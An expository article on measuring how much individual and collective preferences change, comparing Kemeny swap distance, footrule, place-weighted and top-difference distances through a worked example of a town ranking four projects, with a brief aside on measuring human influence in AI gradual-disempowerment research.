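# Measuring how much a society's preferences have changed

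## Why the size of a preference change matters

Measuring preference change means putting a number on how far people's preferences have moved between two points in time. The preferences may belong to a single voter or a whole country, and may concern one yes-or-no question or a long list of options. Statisticians, economists and political scientists have proposed several ways to do this, and a change that is large by one measure can be small, or even zero, by another.

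The size of a preference change matters for the study of influence. A society has influence over an outcome if the outcome would have differed had the society's preferences differed. To measure how much influence it has, one must compare the change in the outcome with the change in preferences, because the same change in outcome indicates less influence if it takes a larger change in preferences to bring it about.

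Suppose two cities, Easton and Weston, each raise their yearly spending on buses by 10 million. The share of residents who wanted more buses had risen from 50 to 52 percent in Easton and from 20 to 80 percent in Weston. Spending rose by 5 million for each percentage point of change in opinion in Easton, and by about 170,000 in Weston. If opinion caused both increases, bus spending was about thirty times as sensitive to opinion in Easton.

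### Influence as sensitivity

People can get what they want without having influenced the outcome, as when a farmer hopes for rain and it rains. *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses the views of the political theorist Brian Barry, who used "luck" for the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" for how much trying increases that probability. On Barry's account, a person has more power if they are decisive across a wider range of unfavourable distributions of preferences, meaning that they can overcome more opposition. A person's power can't be determined from actual events alone, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

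Political scientists draw a similar line between congruence, a match between policy and what the public wants, and responsiveness. *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy* (Ryan, 2026) introduces an exchange in the *Journal of Public Policy* where the distinction came up again. One of the replies, *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, stresses that responsiveness implies that public preferences have a causal effect on outcomes. In another reply, Scudder and Grillos note that some congruence will arise because citizens and their representatives already agreed, and ask "compared to what?" of any observed level of responsiveness. They also point out that preferences may change in response to policy, and that this can be a healthy part of democracy. But it complicates measurement, because if a new policy changes people's minds, their new opinions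 cannot be evidence that opinion shaped the policy.

In *Causation As Influence*, the philosopher David Lewis worked out the idea for causes in general. Someone who finds a machine can learn which parts are connected by wiggling one and seeing what else wiggles. We can't do this with past events, but we can ask what would have happened if an event had gone a little differently. In one example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" instead, the soldiers would have retreated. If the sergeant alone had shouted "Retreat!", they would still have advanced. So only the major influences the soldiers. Lewis adds that influence comes in degrees, which depend partly on how distant the imagined alterations are from what happened and how much their effects differ from one another.

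The account also runs into trouble over distance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the sergeant does have some influence, because the soldiers would have obeyed a different order from the sergeant if it had come before the major's. A defender of the account has to reply that this alteration is too far from the actual events to count. But then "some metric of distance in alterations is required", since similar alterations of the major's order do count. Napel and Widgrén (2004) observe the same need for preferences in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, where they define a player's power by how an outcome responds to slight variations in what the player wants.

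For yes-or-no questions, political scientists can measure the size of a preference change as the change in the percentage of a group who support a proposal. They commonly relate this percentage to policy with the equation Policy = α + β Preferences + e, which Enns (2026) sets out in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Preferences is the percentage in support, α is a constant, e is the error, and the slope β is the responsiveness, or how much the probability of adoption changes as support changes.

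Even when researchers agree on that unit, their choice of method can change the conclusion. Martin Gilens, a political scientist, compared public support for 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 with what the US government later adopted. The estimated relationship was positive for Americans at both the 10th percentile of income (0.31) and the 90th (0.49). Because the two groups agreed on so much, Gilens then kept only the policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points, and concluded that policy was "virtually unrelated" to the desires of low- and middle-income citizens. Enns shows that this restriction can be misleading. It leaves two sets of policies, those the affluent favour more and those they favour less. Adoption can rise with a group's support within each set but show no such trend across the two sets combined, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.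 Enns concludes only that Gilens's data cannot settle whether rich and poor have equal influence.

Some researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence also want a measure of influence. They think people could lose influence slowly, without any single event to mark the loss. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. It can also weaken a less visible safeguard, which is that economies and states have often served people partly because they needed people in order to function. They call for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment, among other responses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) restates their research priorities and adds a call for a formal framework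 that clearly defines the concept. One of those priorities is to find thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened, which requires a scale for measuring influence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a number between 0 (no meaningful agency) and 1 (strong effective influence) as shorthand, partly to describe a world in which people keep formal authority after they have lost the power to change anything. The number doesn't specify how influence is spread among people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its measures on people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. The sensitivity approach has a narrower aim, to measure how outcomes follow preferences, so it needs an exact account of what a preference is.

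### Rankings, profiles and utilities

A ranking lists options from best to worst, without ties. Mathematicians call it a strict total order, which means that for any two options, one ranks above the other, and that if a clinic ranks above buses and buses rank above a park, then the clinic ranks above the park. Four options can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

The five residents of a town each rank four projects: a clinic, new buses, a park and a stadium. Residents 1, 2 and 5 rank them clinic, buses, park, stadium. Residents 3 and 4 rank them buses, clinic, park, stadium. The list of all five rankings is the town's preference profile. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), a study of voting rules, writes a profile of n voters as (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ), where ≻ᵥ is the ranking of voter v. The order of the entries matters because each belongs to a particular person. With 24 possible rankings per resident,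 the town has 7,962,624 possible profiles, and a measure of preference change must assign a number to the gap between any two of them.

The town ranks the projects by pairwise majority vote, so in each pair the project that more residents prefer ranks higher. The clinic beats the buses by three votes to two, and every other contest is unanimous, so the town's ranking is clinic, buses, park, stadium. The clinic is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others one against one. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015) defines a Condorcet method as any rule guaranteed to choose such an option when there is one. Sometimes there is none because majorities can form a circle, as when the clinic beats the buses, the buses beat the park and the park beats the clinic. None of the town's votes below produces a circle.

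Resident 1 prefers the park to the stadium, and the town ranks them the same way. If resident 1 alone had preferred the stadium, the park would still have won by four to one, so on this point resident 1 was lucky in Barry's sense. If all five residents had preferred the stadium, it would have won, so together they have influence over a result that none of them could have changed alone. The vote between the clinic and the buses is closer, and any one of residents 1, 2 and 5 could have changed the result alone.

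A ranking records the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. A utility vector represents strength by giving each option a number. Resident 5 might have utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0 for the clinic, buses, park and stadium, or utilities of 10, 2, 1 and 0. Both vectors give the same ranking, but with the first, resident 5 finds the buses almost as good as the clinic, and with the second, the clinic is far better than anything else. Gambles are a standard way to give the numbers a meaning. With the first vector, resident 5 would be indifferent between having the buses for certain and taking a 90 percent chance of the clinic with a 10 percent chance of the stadium.

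The scale of a person's utilities is arbitrary. Multiplying all of resident 5's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, which is called a positive affine transformation, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. In symbols, u and a·u + b are equivalent whenever a is greater than 0. For example, doubling 10, 9, 1 and 0 and adding 5 gives 25, 23, 7 and 5, and the resident would accept and refuse exactly the same gambles. Because each person's utilities could be doubled without any change in what that person wants, adding up different people's utilities, or claiming that one person's is larger than another's (an interpersonal comparison), needs further justification.

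Rankings avoid this problem but lose information. In *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, voters have underlying costs for each option, and these costs determine their rankings. Many sets of costs fit the same rankings, so a voting rule that uses only the rankings cannot always find the option with the lowest total cost. For the same reason, a measure of preference change that uses only rankings will miss any change in how strongly people care about the options if their order stays the same.

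### What a distance must satisfy

In mathematics a metric, or distance, is a rule d that assigns a number to any two things of a given kind and obeys three conditions. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) lists them for a space that contains voters and candidates, and they are the same when x, y and z stand for rankings or for whole profiles:

- Positive definiteness: d(x, y) ≥ 0, and d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x = y. Two different profiles always lie some distance apart.
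- Symmetry: d(x, y) = d(y, x). A change of heart and its undoing have the same size.
- Triangle inequality: d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≥ d(x, z). A society whose preferences moved by 2 units one year and by 3 the next cannot have moved by more than 5 over both years.

Many rules meet all three conditions. One of the simplest gives 0 to identical profiles and 1 to any two that differ. It is almost useless here, because it would count one resident changing their mind about a stadium as much as a drastic change in everyone's opinions. Doubling any metric also gives a metric. The conditions exclude some bad measures, but choosing among the rest requires other arguments.

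### Four changes in the town

Suppose that the town's preferences change in one of four ways, each starting from the original profile.

| Change | What the residents do | The town's ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The reversal | Resident 5 turns the whole ranking upside down: stadium, park, buses, clinic | Buses, clinic, park, stadium |
| The shared swap | All five residents exchange park and stadium | Clinic, buses, stadium, park |
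| The top swap | Resident 5 exchanges clinic and buses | Buses, clinic, park, stadium |
| The trade | Residents 3 and 5 exchange rankings | Clinic, buses, park, stadium |

In the reversal, resident 5 moves the buses above the clinic, which turns a 3–2 vote for the clinic into a 3–2 vote for the buses. The other five contests go from 5–0 to 4–1, with the same winners. The top swap changes the clinic-buses vote in the same way and leaves the other contests unanimous. In the shared swap, the stadium beats the park 5–0. After the trade, the clinic still beats the buses 3–2, but resident 3 now prefers the clinic and resident 5 now prefers the buses.

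The reversal and the top swap lead to the same town ranking. If resident 5's change of mind was much larger in the reversal, the town's ranking was more sensitive in the top swap, where a small change was enough to produce the same result. A pollster who uses the percentage method and asks only about the clinic and the buses would miss this difference, because support for the clinic drops from 60 to 40 percent in both cases. Asking about the park and the stadium would reveal a difference, since support for the park falls to 80 percent in the reversal and stays at 100 percent in the top swap. But then someone has to decide how to combine the answers from all six pairs.

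In the trade, two residents swapped rankings, so three still held one ranking and two the other, and the town's ranking stayed the same. Someone who cares only about those totals will say that the town's preferences did not change and that an unchanged result is expected. But because two people changed their minds, the result can also look like a sign that the town's ranking does not depend on what its residents prefer.

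Which of the four changes was the largest depends on how we measure size. The reversal could be considered the largest because resident 5 changed their mind about every pair of projects. The shared swap could be too, because it involved every resident, although each changed only the order of the two projects they liked least. Someone who thinks first places matter most may want to give extra weight to the top swap, which changed resident 5's favourite project.

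## The swap distance between two rankings

The swap distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite order. The four projects (clinic, buses, park and stadium) make six pairs. In the top swap, only the clinic and the buses change order, so the distance is 1. In the reversal, all six pairs change order, so the distance is 6. In the shared swap, each resident moves a distance of 1. In the trade, residents 3 and 5 each move a distance of 1 and the others don't move. A single figure for the town also requires choosing how to combine the residents' distances.

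Statisticians usually call this the Kendall tau distance, after Maurice Kendall. In *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938), he proposed a coefficient for comparing two rankings of the same objects that can be calculated from the number of reversed pairs. Economists often call it the Kemeny distance, after the mathematician John Kemeny, who in 1959 set out conditions that only this distance meets. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, list several more names, including bubble-sort distance and inversion metric, and trace its use to Gabriel Cramer in 1750.

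### Reversed pairs and exchanges of neighbours

The swap distance is also the smallest number of exchanges of neighbours that turns one ranking into the other, where neighbours are options in adjacent places. Resident 5 could carry out the reversal in these steps, starting from clinic, buses, park, stadium:

1. clinic, buses, stadium, park
2. clinic, stadium, buses, park
3. stadium, clinic, buses, park
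4. stadium, clinic, park, buses
5. stadium, park, clinic, buses
6. stadium, park, buses, clinic

That took six exchanges, the same as the number of reversed pairs. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, sketch a proof that the two counts are always equal. Exchanging two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, because every other option stays above both of them or below both of them. Each exchange can therefore correct at most one reversed pair, so six reversed pairs need at least six exchanges. Six are also enough, because any ranking that differs from the target has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. If every neighbouring pair were in the right order, the whole ranking would be. Exchanging a wrongly ordered neighbouring pair corrects it and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, and one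 can repeat this until no reversed pairs remain.

The rule that only neighbours may change places matters. If resident 5 could exchange any two projects in one step, the reversal would take two steps, clinic with stadium and buses with park. The smallest number of such unrestricted exchanges is the Cayley distance. Exchanging only the clinic and the stadium reverses five pairs, but its Cayley distance is 1, the same as the top swap's.

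With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so this is the largest possible swap distance: 6 for four options and 45 for ten. Dividing by it gives the normalised swap distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

normalised distance = (number of reversed pairs) / (m(m − 1)/2)

The normalised distance is the share of pairs that changed order, which is also the chance that two options picked at random changed order. With four options, it is 1 when the ranking is reversed and 1/6 when only the top two options swap places. Kendall's coefficient is 1 minus twice the normalised distance, so it is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 2/3 for the swap of the top two.

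### Ties

Suppose that resident 5 stops caring which of the clinic and the buses comes first. Kemeny's formula covers such cases. For each pair of options i and j, a ranking gets a score k of 1 if i is above j, −1 if j is above i, and 0 if they tie. Taking each pair once, the distance between two rankings is

K = ½ Σ |k − k′|

where k and k′ are the scores of the pair in the two rankings. A reversed pair goes from 1 to −1 and adds 1 to the total. A pair that ties in only one of the rankings adds ½. A pair that ties in both adds nothing.

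The half follows from treating indifference as a midpoint. Resident 5 can go from preferring the clinic to preferring the buses through indifference, and the two stages differ only in that the projects have swapped roles. If each stage counted for less than ½, changing through indifference would give a shorter distance than changing directly, which breaks the triangle inequality. Values above ½ don't break it, and *Distance and Consensus for Preference Relations Corresponding to Ordered Partitions* (Mirkin and Fenner, 2019) mentions a family of distances with values from ½ to 1. But with any value above ½, the two stages add up to more than the whole change.

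If resident 5 became indifferent between all four projects, the distance would be 6 × ½ = 3. Exchanging the second and last options on a list of four is also a change of 3, but it leaves a person with a definite favourite and clear views about the rest. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, find it hard to accept that losing every preference is no larger a change, because someone who is indifferent between everything might choose any option from any menu.

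Some papers count each reversal once and others count it twice, so readers need to check which count a paper uses. Mirkin and Fenner sum over ordered pairs, so the clinic and the buses appear as both clinic–buses and buses–clinic, and reversing them adds 2. Can and Storcken's formula also gives 2, and Nishimura and Ok point out that Kemeny's original distance is twice the number of reversals. Farnoud and colleagues and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) count each reversal once. Kemeny's distance is doubled because he wanted the smallest possible distance to be 1. When ties are allowed, the smallest change is making or breaking a tie, so that change counts as 1 and a reversal counts as 2.

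Doubling the distance makes no difference within a single study, but it matters when comparing two studies. If one researcher finds that spending rose by 1 million per reversal, another who uses the doubled distance on the same data will report half a million per unit. Normalising removes this difference, as long as the researcher who doubled the distance also doubles the maximum, to m(m − 1).

### Kemeny's conditions

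Kemeny wanted a distance in order to find a consensus. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total swap distance from the voters' rankings. In the town, that ranking is clinic, buses, park, stadium, with a total of 2, because residents 3 and 4 each disagree with it about one pair. Putting the buses first would give a total of 3. The distance between two given rankings is easy to compute, but finding the Kemeny ranking is hard when there are many options. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* includes a proof that deciding whether some ranking has a total at or below a given number is NP-complete even with three voters, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

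Instead of picking a distance and defending it, Kemeny listed conditions that a reasonable distance should meet. Can and Storcken state them as follows.

- Metric: the distance meets the three conditions for a metric, including symmetry and the triangle inequality.
- Betweenness: if a person goes from one ranking to another by way of a ranking that lies between them, the distances of the two stages add up exactly to the whole. A ranking lies between two others if it keeps every order on which they agree. Resident 5 might exchange the clinic and the buses one year and the park and the stadium the next. The total change is then the sum of the two.
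- Neutrality: renaming the options leaves the distance the same. Exchanging the clinic and the buses in the top two places is as large a change as exchanging the park and the stadium would be if they held those places.
- Reducibility: if both rankings have the same options in the same order at the top or the bottom, deleting those options leaves the distance the same. In the shared swap, the clinic and the buses stay first and second, so the change would be just as large if the list contained only the park and the stadium.
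- Normalisation: the smallest distance above zero is 1. This mostly sets a unit, like choosing metres over feet. But Can and Storcken apply the conditions to every list of options, so the unit must also be the same on a list of four as on a list of forty.

Kemeny proved that only the swap distance, with each reversal counted as 2, meets all five conditions. Can and Storcken prove that reducibility is unnecessary, because any distance that meets the other four conditions meets it too.

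The central step in their proof compares two ways of making the same change. Because of neutrality, the size of an exchange of neighbours can depend only on the places where it happens. Let a be the size of an exchange in places one and two, and b the size of an exchange in places two and three. Suppose that resident 5 keeps the stadium last and turns the other three projects upside down, from clinic, buses, park to park, buses, clinic. There are two routes:

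- Exchange the clinic and the buses, then the clinic and the park, then the buses and the park. These exchanges happen in places one and two, two and three, and one and two, so the total is 2a + b.
- Exchange the buses and the park, then the clinic and the park, then the clinic and the buses. These happen in places two and three, one and two, and two and three, so the total is a + 2b.

Neither route reverses the same pair twice, so under betweenness both totals must equal the distance from start to finish. Then 2a + b = a + 2b, so a = b. The same argument one place further down shows that a swap in places three and four also has size a, and so on for longer lists. Any change of ranking can be made by swapping neighbours, once for each reversed pair, so its size must be a times the number of reversed pairs. Normalisation fixes a, and the midpoint argument extends the result to ties.

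Farnoud and colleagues had already proved the result for rankings without ties and conjectured that it held with ties. Can and Storcken show that none of the four remaining conditions follows from the others. For example, the metric that assigns 0 to identical rankings and 1 to different ones is neutral and has a smallest positive distance of 1, but it fails betweenness. A distance that gives one chosen option double weight satisfies betweenness but not neutrality.

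### Which condition a critic should reject

The swap distance counts a change at the top of a ranking the same as one at the bottom, but many people think a change at the top matters more. Farnoud and colleagues looked for a distance that fits this view. Reducibility is the condition that most obviously conflicts with it, because it rules out any effect of the unchanged options above and below a change. In their version, the position of a block of consecutive options in the two rankings must not affect the distance. Dropping reducibility changes nothing, however, because it follows from the other conditions. A critic has to give up betweenness or neutrality instead, depending on the objection.

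Betweenness rules out any effect of place, even without neutrality. Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024) prove in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* that, under betweenness, each pair of options has its own fixed weight and the distance is the sum of the weights of the reversed pairs. Reversing the clinic and the buses may count for more than reversing the park and the stadium, but it must count the same whether the clinic and the buses are the resident's top two options or the bottom two. A critic who wants place to matter therefore has to weaken betweenness. If exchanging the top two options counted as 2 and any other exchange as 1, the two routes above would total 5 and 4, and betweenness would require the distance to equal both. Farnoud and colleagues replace betweenness with a weaker condition, that at least one intermediate ranking must lie on a shortest route, and the distance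 is then 4.

Betweenness also rules out any discount for large changes. Combined with neutrality, it makes the reversal exactly six times as large as the top swap. Someone might agree that the reversal is larger but doubt that it is six times as large, perhaps because a person who has changed their mind about the clinic will reconsider the other projects more easily. The square root of the swap distance would suit them better. It is also a neutral metric and puts changes in the same order of size, but it makes the reversal only about 2.4 times as large as the top swap. Both changes had the same effect on the town's ranking, so the choice of distance alone determines whether the town was six times or about 2.4 times as sensitive to resident 5 in the top swap as in the reversal.

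An argument for betweenness is that the total measured change doesn't depend on how often residents are surveyed, as long as nobody changes back. If resident 5 went through the six steps of the reversal over six years, annual surveys would record six changes of 1, and surveys at only the start and end would record one change of 6. With the square root, the annual changes would still sum to 6, but the overall change would be 2.4. A resident who reversed a ranking one year and restored it the next would have moved 12 in total, but comparing the first and last surveys would give 0.

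Neutrality spares a researcher from deciding whether clinics matter more than parks, but it also prevents the measure from reflecting how alike two options are. Farnoud and colleagues use the example of a ranking of the best cities to live in. Exchanging Toronto and Calgary is unlikely to change anyone's view of life in Canada, while exchanging Melbourne and Vienna moves one continent above another. They argue that exchanging similar options should add less to the distance. A researcher who agrees can keep betweenness and give pairs different weights. Researchers then have to choose the weights, and they may choose different ones.

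### When the list of options changes

The swap distance depends on the list of options, which is easiest to see when some options are nearly the same. Suppose the town splits the stadium into three options, at the north, south and east sites, which residents regard as almost interchangeable. Resident 5 used to rank the park above the stadium and now prefers the stadium. This change reverses one pair on the old list but three on the new one, because the park falls below all three stadiums. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) proves that, in general, splitting an option into w copies that stay together in the ranking turns each reversal involving that option into w reversals. If the other option in the pair is also split, the numbers of copies multiply, so two parks and three stadiums would produce six reversals.

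The new list has six options, and so 15 pairs. The table shows what happens to three changes by resident 5, assuming that the whole reversal also reverses the order of the three sites.

| Change by resident 5 | Swap distance, four options | Normalised | Swap distance, six options | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange clinic and buses | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Move the stadium, or all three stadiums, above the park | 1 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.20 |
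| Reverse the whole ranking | 6 | 1.00 | 15 | 1.00 |

Splitting the stadium changes the relative size of the resident's two changes of mind. Before the split, the change about the clinic was as large as the one about the stadium, and afterwards it is a third as large. Normalising doesn't fix this because it divides both figures by 15.

The same problem affects comparisons between places. Suppose a neighbouring town's residents have the same opinions, but its survey lists three stadiums where the first town's lists one. In each town, one resident comes to prefer stadiums to the park, and both councils respond in the same way. The raw distance is three times as large in the neighbouring town, so its council looks a third as responsive. Normalising removes most of the difference, giving 0.20 for the neighbouring town and 0.17 for the first. But if the resident in each town had instead swapped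 the clinic and the buses in their ranking, the raw distances would have been equal, and normalising would make the first town's change look two and a half times as large as its neighbour's.

Adding an option that stays in the same place has a similar effect. If the town's list gained a library that everyone always ranked last, no swap distance would change, as reducibility requires, but the normalised distance for one exchange of neighbours would fall from 1/6 to 1/10. A pollster could make any change of opinion look small by padding a survey with options that nobody feels strongly about.

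Normalising helps when lists differ greatly in length. A survey with 50 options has 1,225 pairs and one with 5 has 10, so their raw distances are very hard to compare. Two random rankings disagree on half the pairs on average, whatever the length of the list. In either survey, a normalised distance of 0.5 therefore means that a person's old ranking matches their new one about as well as a random ranking would.

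Another solution is to remove the duplicates or reduce their weight. Kumar and Vassilvitskii describe a version of the swap distance in which each option has a weight, and a reversed pair counts as the product of the two weights. If each stadium has a weight of 1/3 and the other projects have a weight of 1, moving all three stadiums above the park counts as 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as on the old list. They also propose a version that multiplies each reversal by how different the two options are. This version alone wouldn't solve the town's problem. Exchanges among the three stadiums would add almost nothing to the distance, but the park differs from each of them as much as it did from the original, so moving all three above it would still count as about 3.

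Both methods need someone to decide which options are duplicates, because the rankings alone can't settle this. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) defines perfect clones as candidates that every voter ranks consecutively, and approximate clones as candidates that every voter ranks close together. The three stadiums would fit one of these definitions. But all five residents of the town rank the clinic and the buses next to each other, so those two are also perfect clones. Merging every set of clones would erase the town's only disagreement, which is whether the clinic or the buses should rank higher.

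Sometimes an option disappears between surveys, perhaps because the council has built it. The swap distance needs both rankings to cover the same options, so the simplest approach is to drop any that are missing from either list. In the shared swap, dropping the stadium would leave every resident with the same ranking of clinic, buses and park as before, so the distance would be zero even though the whole town had changed its mind. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) discusses how to compare lists that have only some members in common, such as the results of two search engines.

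## Distances that depend on where a ranking changes

People's choices support the objection that a change at the top of a ranking should count for more than one at the bottom. Nishimura and Ok illustrate this with a person who ranks five options in the order x₁ to x₅. Exchanging x₁ and x₂ reverses one pair, and so does exchanging x₄ and x₅, so the swap distance is the same. But the two exchanges change the person's choice from different numbers of menus, where a menu is any set of two or more options. Exchanging x₄ and x₅ changes the choice only from the menu {x₄, x₅}, because the person picks one of them only when nothing else is available. Exchanging x₁ and x₂ changes the choice from all eight menus that contain both, since each of the other three options can be on the menu or off it (2 × 2 × 2).

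They also give the example of the 2020 US presidential election, which had four main tickets. Two voters who both put Trump first but disagreed about the order of the two minor tickets cast the same vote, while two who disagreed only about the order of Trump and Biden cast opposite votes. The swap distance between the two voters is the same in both cases.

### The footrule distance

The footrule distance is the total number of places by which options move between two rankings. In the reversal, the clinic and the stadium each move three places and the buses and the park each move one, so the distance is 8. Swapping two neighbouring options moves each of them one place, so the distance is 2 whether the swap is at the top of the list or the bottom. The objection therefore applies to the footrule too.

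For larger changes, the footrule distance can differ from the swap distance on which of two changes is larger. Suppose that resident 5 moves the park and the stadium above the other two projects, giving park, stadium, clinic, buses. This reverses four pairs, and every project moves two places, so the footrule distance is 8, the same as for the reversal. If resident 5 had instead exchanged the clinic and the stadium, five pairs would be reversed, but the footrule distance would be only 6.

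There is a limit to this disagreement. The mathematicians Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved that

K ≤ F ≤ 2K

where K is the swap distance and F is the footrule distance. The upper limit follows from the fact that one exchange of neighbours moves two options by one place each, so K exchanges can move options by at most 2K places in total. A single exchange reaches this limit. The lower limit is harder to prove, but long lists come close to it. Exchanging the first and last of ten options reverses 17 pairs and moves options by 18 places. Because of the inequality, switching from one distance to the other can at most double or halve the relative size of two changes, and so the relative responsiveness that a researcher calculates from them.

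### Weights on places

We can answer the objection directly by giving each swap of adjacent projects a weight that depends on its position in the ranking. With four projects, there are three weights, one for each pair of adjacent places. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, swapping the top two projects has size 3, and swapping the park and the stadium at the bottom has size 1.

When routes between two rankings have different totals, the usual rule is to take the route with the smallest total. For the reversal, the six-step route listed earlier totals 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 10. A route that first moves the clinic all the way down, then the buses, then the park, totals 14. No route totals less than 10, because at least one exchange must put a new project in first place and at least two must bring the park and the stadium into the top half. That leaves at most three of the six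 exchanges with the lowest weight.

In *Weighted distances between preferences*, Can (2014) gives two conditions that lead to a class of measures that weight changes by their place in the ranking. He finds that the measure based on the lowest-weight route between two rankings is the only metric in the class that generalises Kemeny's distance. He also notes that a disagreement at the top may seem smaller than one at the bottom, so the weights can increase down the list. Increasing weights would suit a town that has to cancel one of its four projects, since each resident's vote would depend on what they rank last.

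Kumar and Vassilvitskii use place weights differently. They assign a weight to each step between adjacent places. Each option then gets the average weight of the steps it crosses, or 1 if it doesn't move, and each reversed pair adds the product of its two options' averages to the distance. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) uses this distance with weights that shrink exponentially down the list, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for four options. Swapping the top two options then counts as 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and swapping the bottom two as 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, so the top swap counts 16 times as much. With the same weights, the top swap counts only four times as much (1/2 against 1/8) if the distance is the smallest total weight of adjacent swaps that turn one ranking into the other. Papers that report identical weights can therefore measure change very differently.

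With place weights, Kumar and Vassilvitskii's distance sometimes violates the triangle inequality, although they state that it never does. With costs of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the reversal has a size of about 0.44, while the six exchanges on the route listed earlier add up to about 0.42, so the direct change is larger than the same change made in steps. Their proof converts the place costs into weights on the options. It is valid if those weights stay fixed, but they depend on which two rankings one compares, so they differ from one step to the next. The cheapest-route rule satisfies the inequality because following one cheapest route and then another is itself a route.

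### The top-difference distance

Nishimura and Ok derive their distance from choices instead of picking weights. For any menu S, let M(S) be the set of options that a person might choose from it under the first ranking, and M′(S) the set under the second. These are the options that nothing else on the menu beats. The top-difference distance is

D = Σ |M(S) △ M′(S)|

where △ picks out the options that belong to one set but not the other, the bars count them, and the sum covers every menu. If neither ranking has ties, each set contains only one option. A menu then adds 2 if the two favourites differ and 0 if they are the same, so D is twice the number of menus from which the person's choice would change.

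The town's four projects make 11 menus: six with two projects, four with three, and one with all four. The reversal changes the choice from every menu, so its size is 22. The top swap changes the choice from the four menus that contain both the clinic and the buses, so its size is 8. Swapping the park and the stadium changes the choice only from the menu that contains just those two, so its size is 2.

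| Change by one resident | Swap | Footrule | Weights 3, 2, 1 | Top-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange clinic and buses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Exchange buses and park | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Exchange park and stadium | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reverse the whole ranking | 6 | 8 | 10 | 22 |

Listing menus soon becomes impractical, because ten options make 1,013 of them. For rankings without ties, Nishimura and Ok prove a shorter formula:

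D = 2(2ⁿ − 1) − Σ 2^(c + 1)

Here n is the number of options. The sum has one term for each option, and c is the number of options that rank below that option both before and after the change. In the top swap, c is 2 for the clinic, 2 for the buses, 1 for the park and 0 for the stadium, so the distance is 30 − (8 + 8 + 4 + 2) = 8.

Like Kemeny, Nishimura and Ok also derive their distance from conditions. They break a change into steps, each of which adds or removes one comparison. In the top swap, resident 5 first stops ranking the clinic above the buses and then starts ranking the buses above the clinic. Their conditions are:

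- Additivity: the sizes of the steps add up to the size of the whole change, as long as the steps come in a suitable order. A person can stop ranking one option above another only if every option that will end up above the lower one is already there. This is weaker than betweenness, which requires sizes to add up along many more routes.
- Unit: suppose that a person ranks two options below everything else and makes no other comparisons. Coming to prefer one of the two to the other is a change of size 1.
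- Doubling: the size of a step doubles with each additional option that doesn't rank above the lower option in the comparison.
- Strict preference: only strict preferences count, so the distance between being indifferent to all options and being unable to compare any of them is zero. This condition has no effect on rankings without ties.

Doubling is the condition that makes changes near the top of a ranking count more. When resident 5 stops ranking the clinic above the buses, the buses become an acceptable choice from any menu that contains both. The park and the stadium don't rank above the buses, so each can be on or off the menu. That makes four menus, so the step has size 4. When resident 5 then starts ranking the buses above the clinic, the clinic stops being an acceptable choice from the same four menus, which adds another 4. The same two steps for the park and the stadium have size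 1 each.

The top-difference distance between two rankings is also the smallest total weight of any route from one to the other. With n options, exchanging places k and k + 1 has weight 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the weights for four options are 8, 4 and 2. The six-step route for the reversal has total weight 2 + 4 + 8 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 22.

The top-difference distance also treats indifference differently from Kemeny's distance. Under Kemeny's distance, swapping the second and last of four strictly ranked options is as large a change as becoming indifferent between all four. Under the top-difference distance, the swap measures 8 and the move to indifference 17.

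The largest possible top-difference distance between rankings without ties is 2(2ⁿ − n − 1), which is 22 for four options, 52 for five and 114 for six. If ties are allowed, the maximums are 26, 70 and 178. Resident 5 would reach 26 by going from liking the clinic and the buses equally, with the park third and the stadium last, to liking the park and the stadium equally, with the clinic third and the buses last. The choice of maximum affects the normalised distance: the top swap is 36 percent of the four-option maximum without ties and 31 percent of the maximum with them.

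Adding an option can change this distance, depending on where people rank it. If the town adds a library that everyone ranks last, each old menu now appears both with and without the library, and people choose the same thing from both versions, so every distance doubles. If everyone ranks the library first, they choose it whenever it is available, so no distance changes.

### Why weighted distances have no fixed limit

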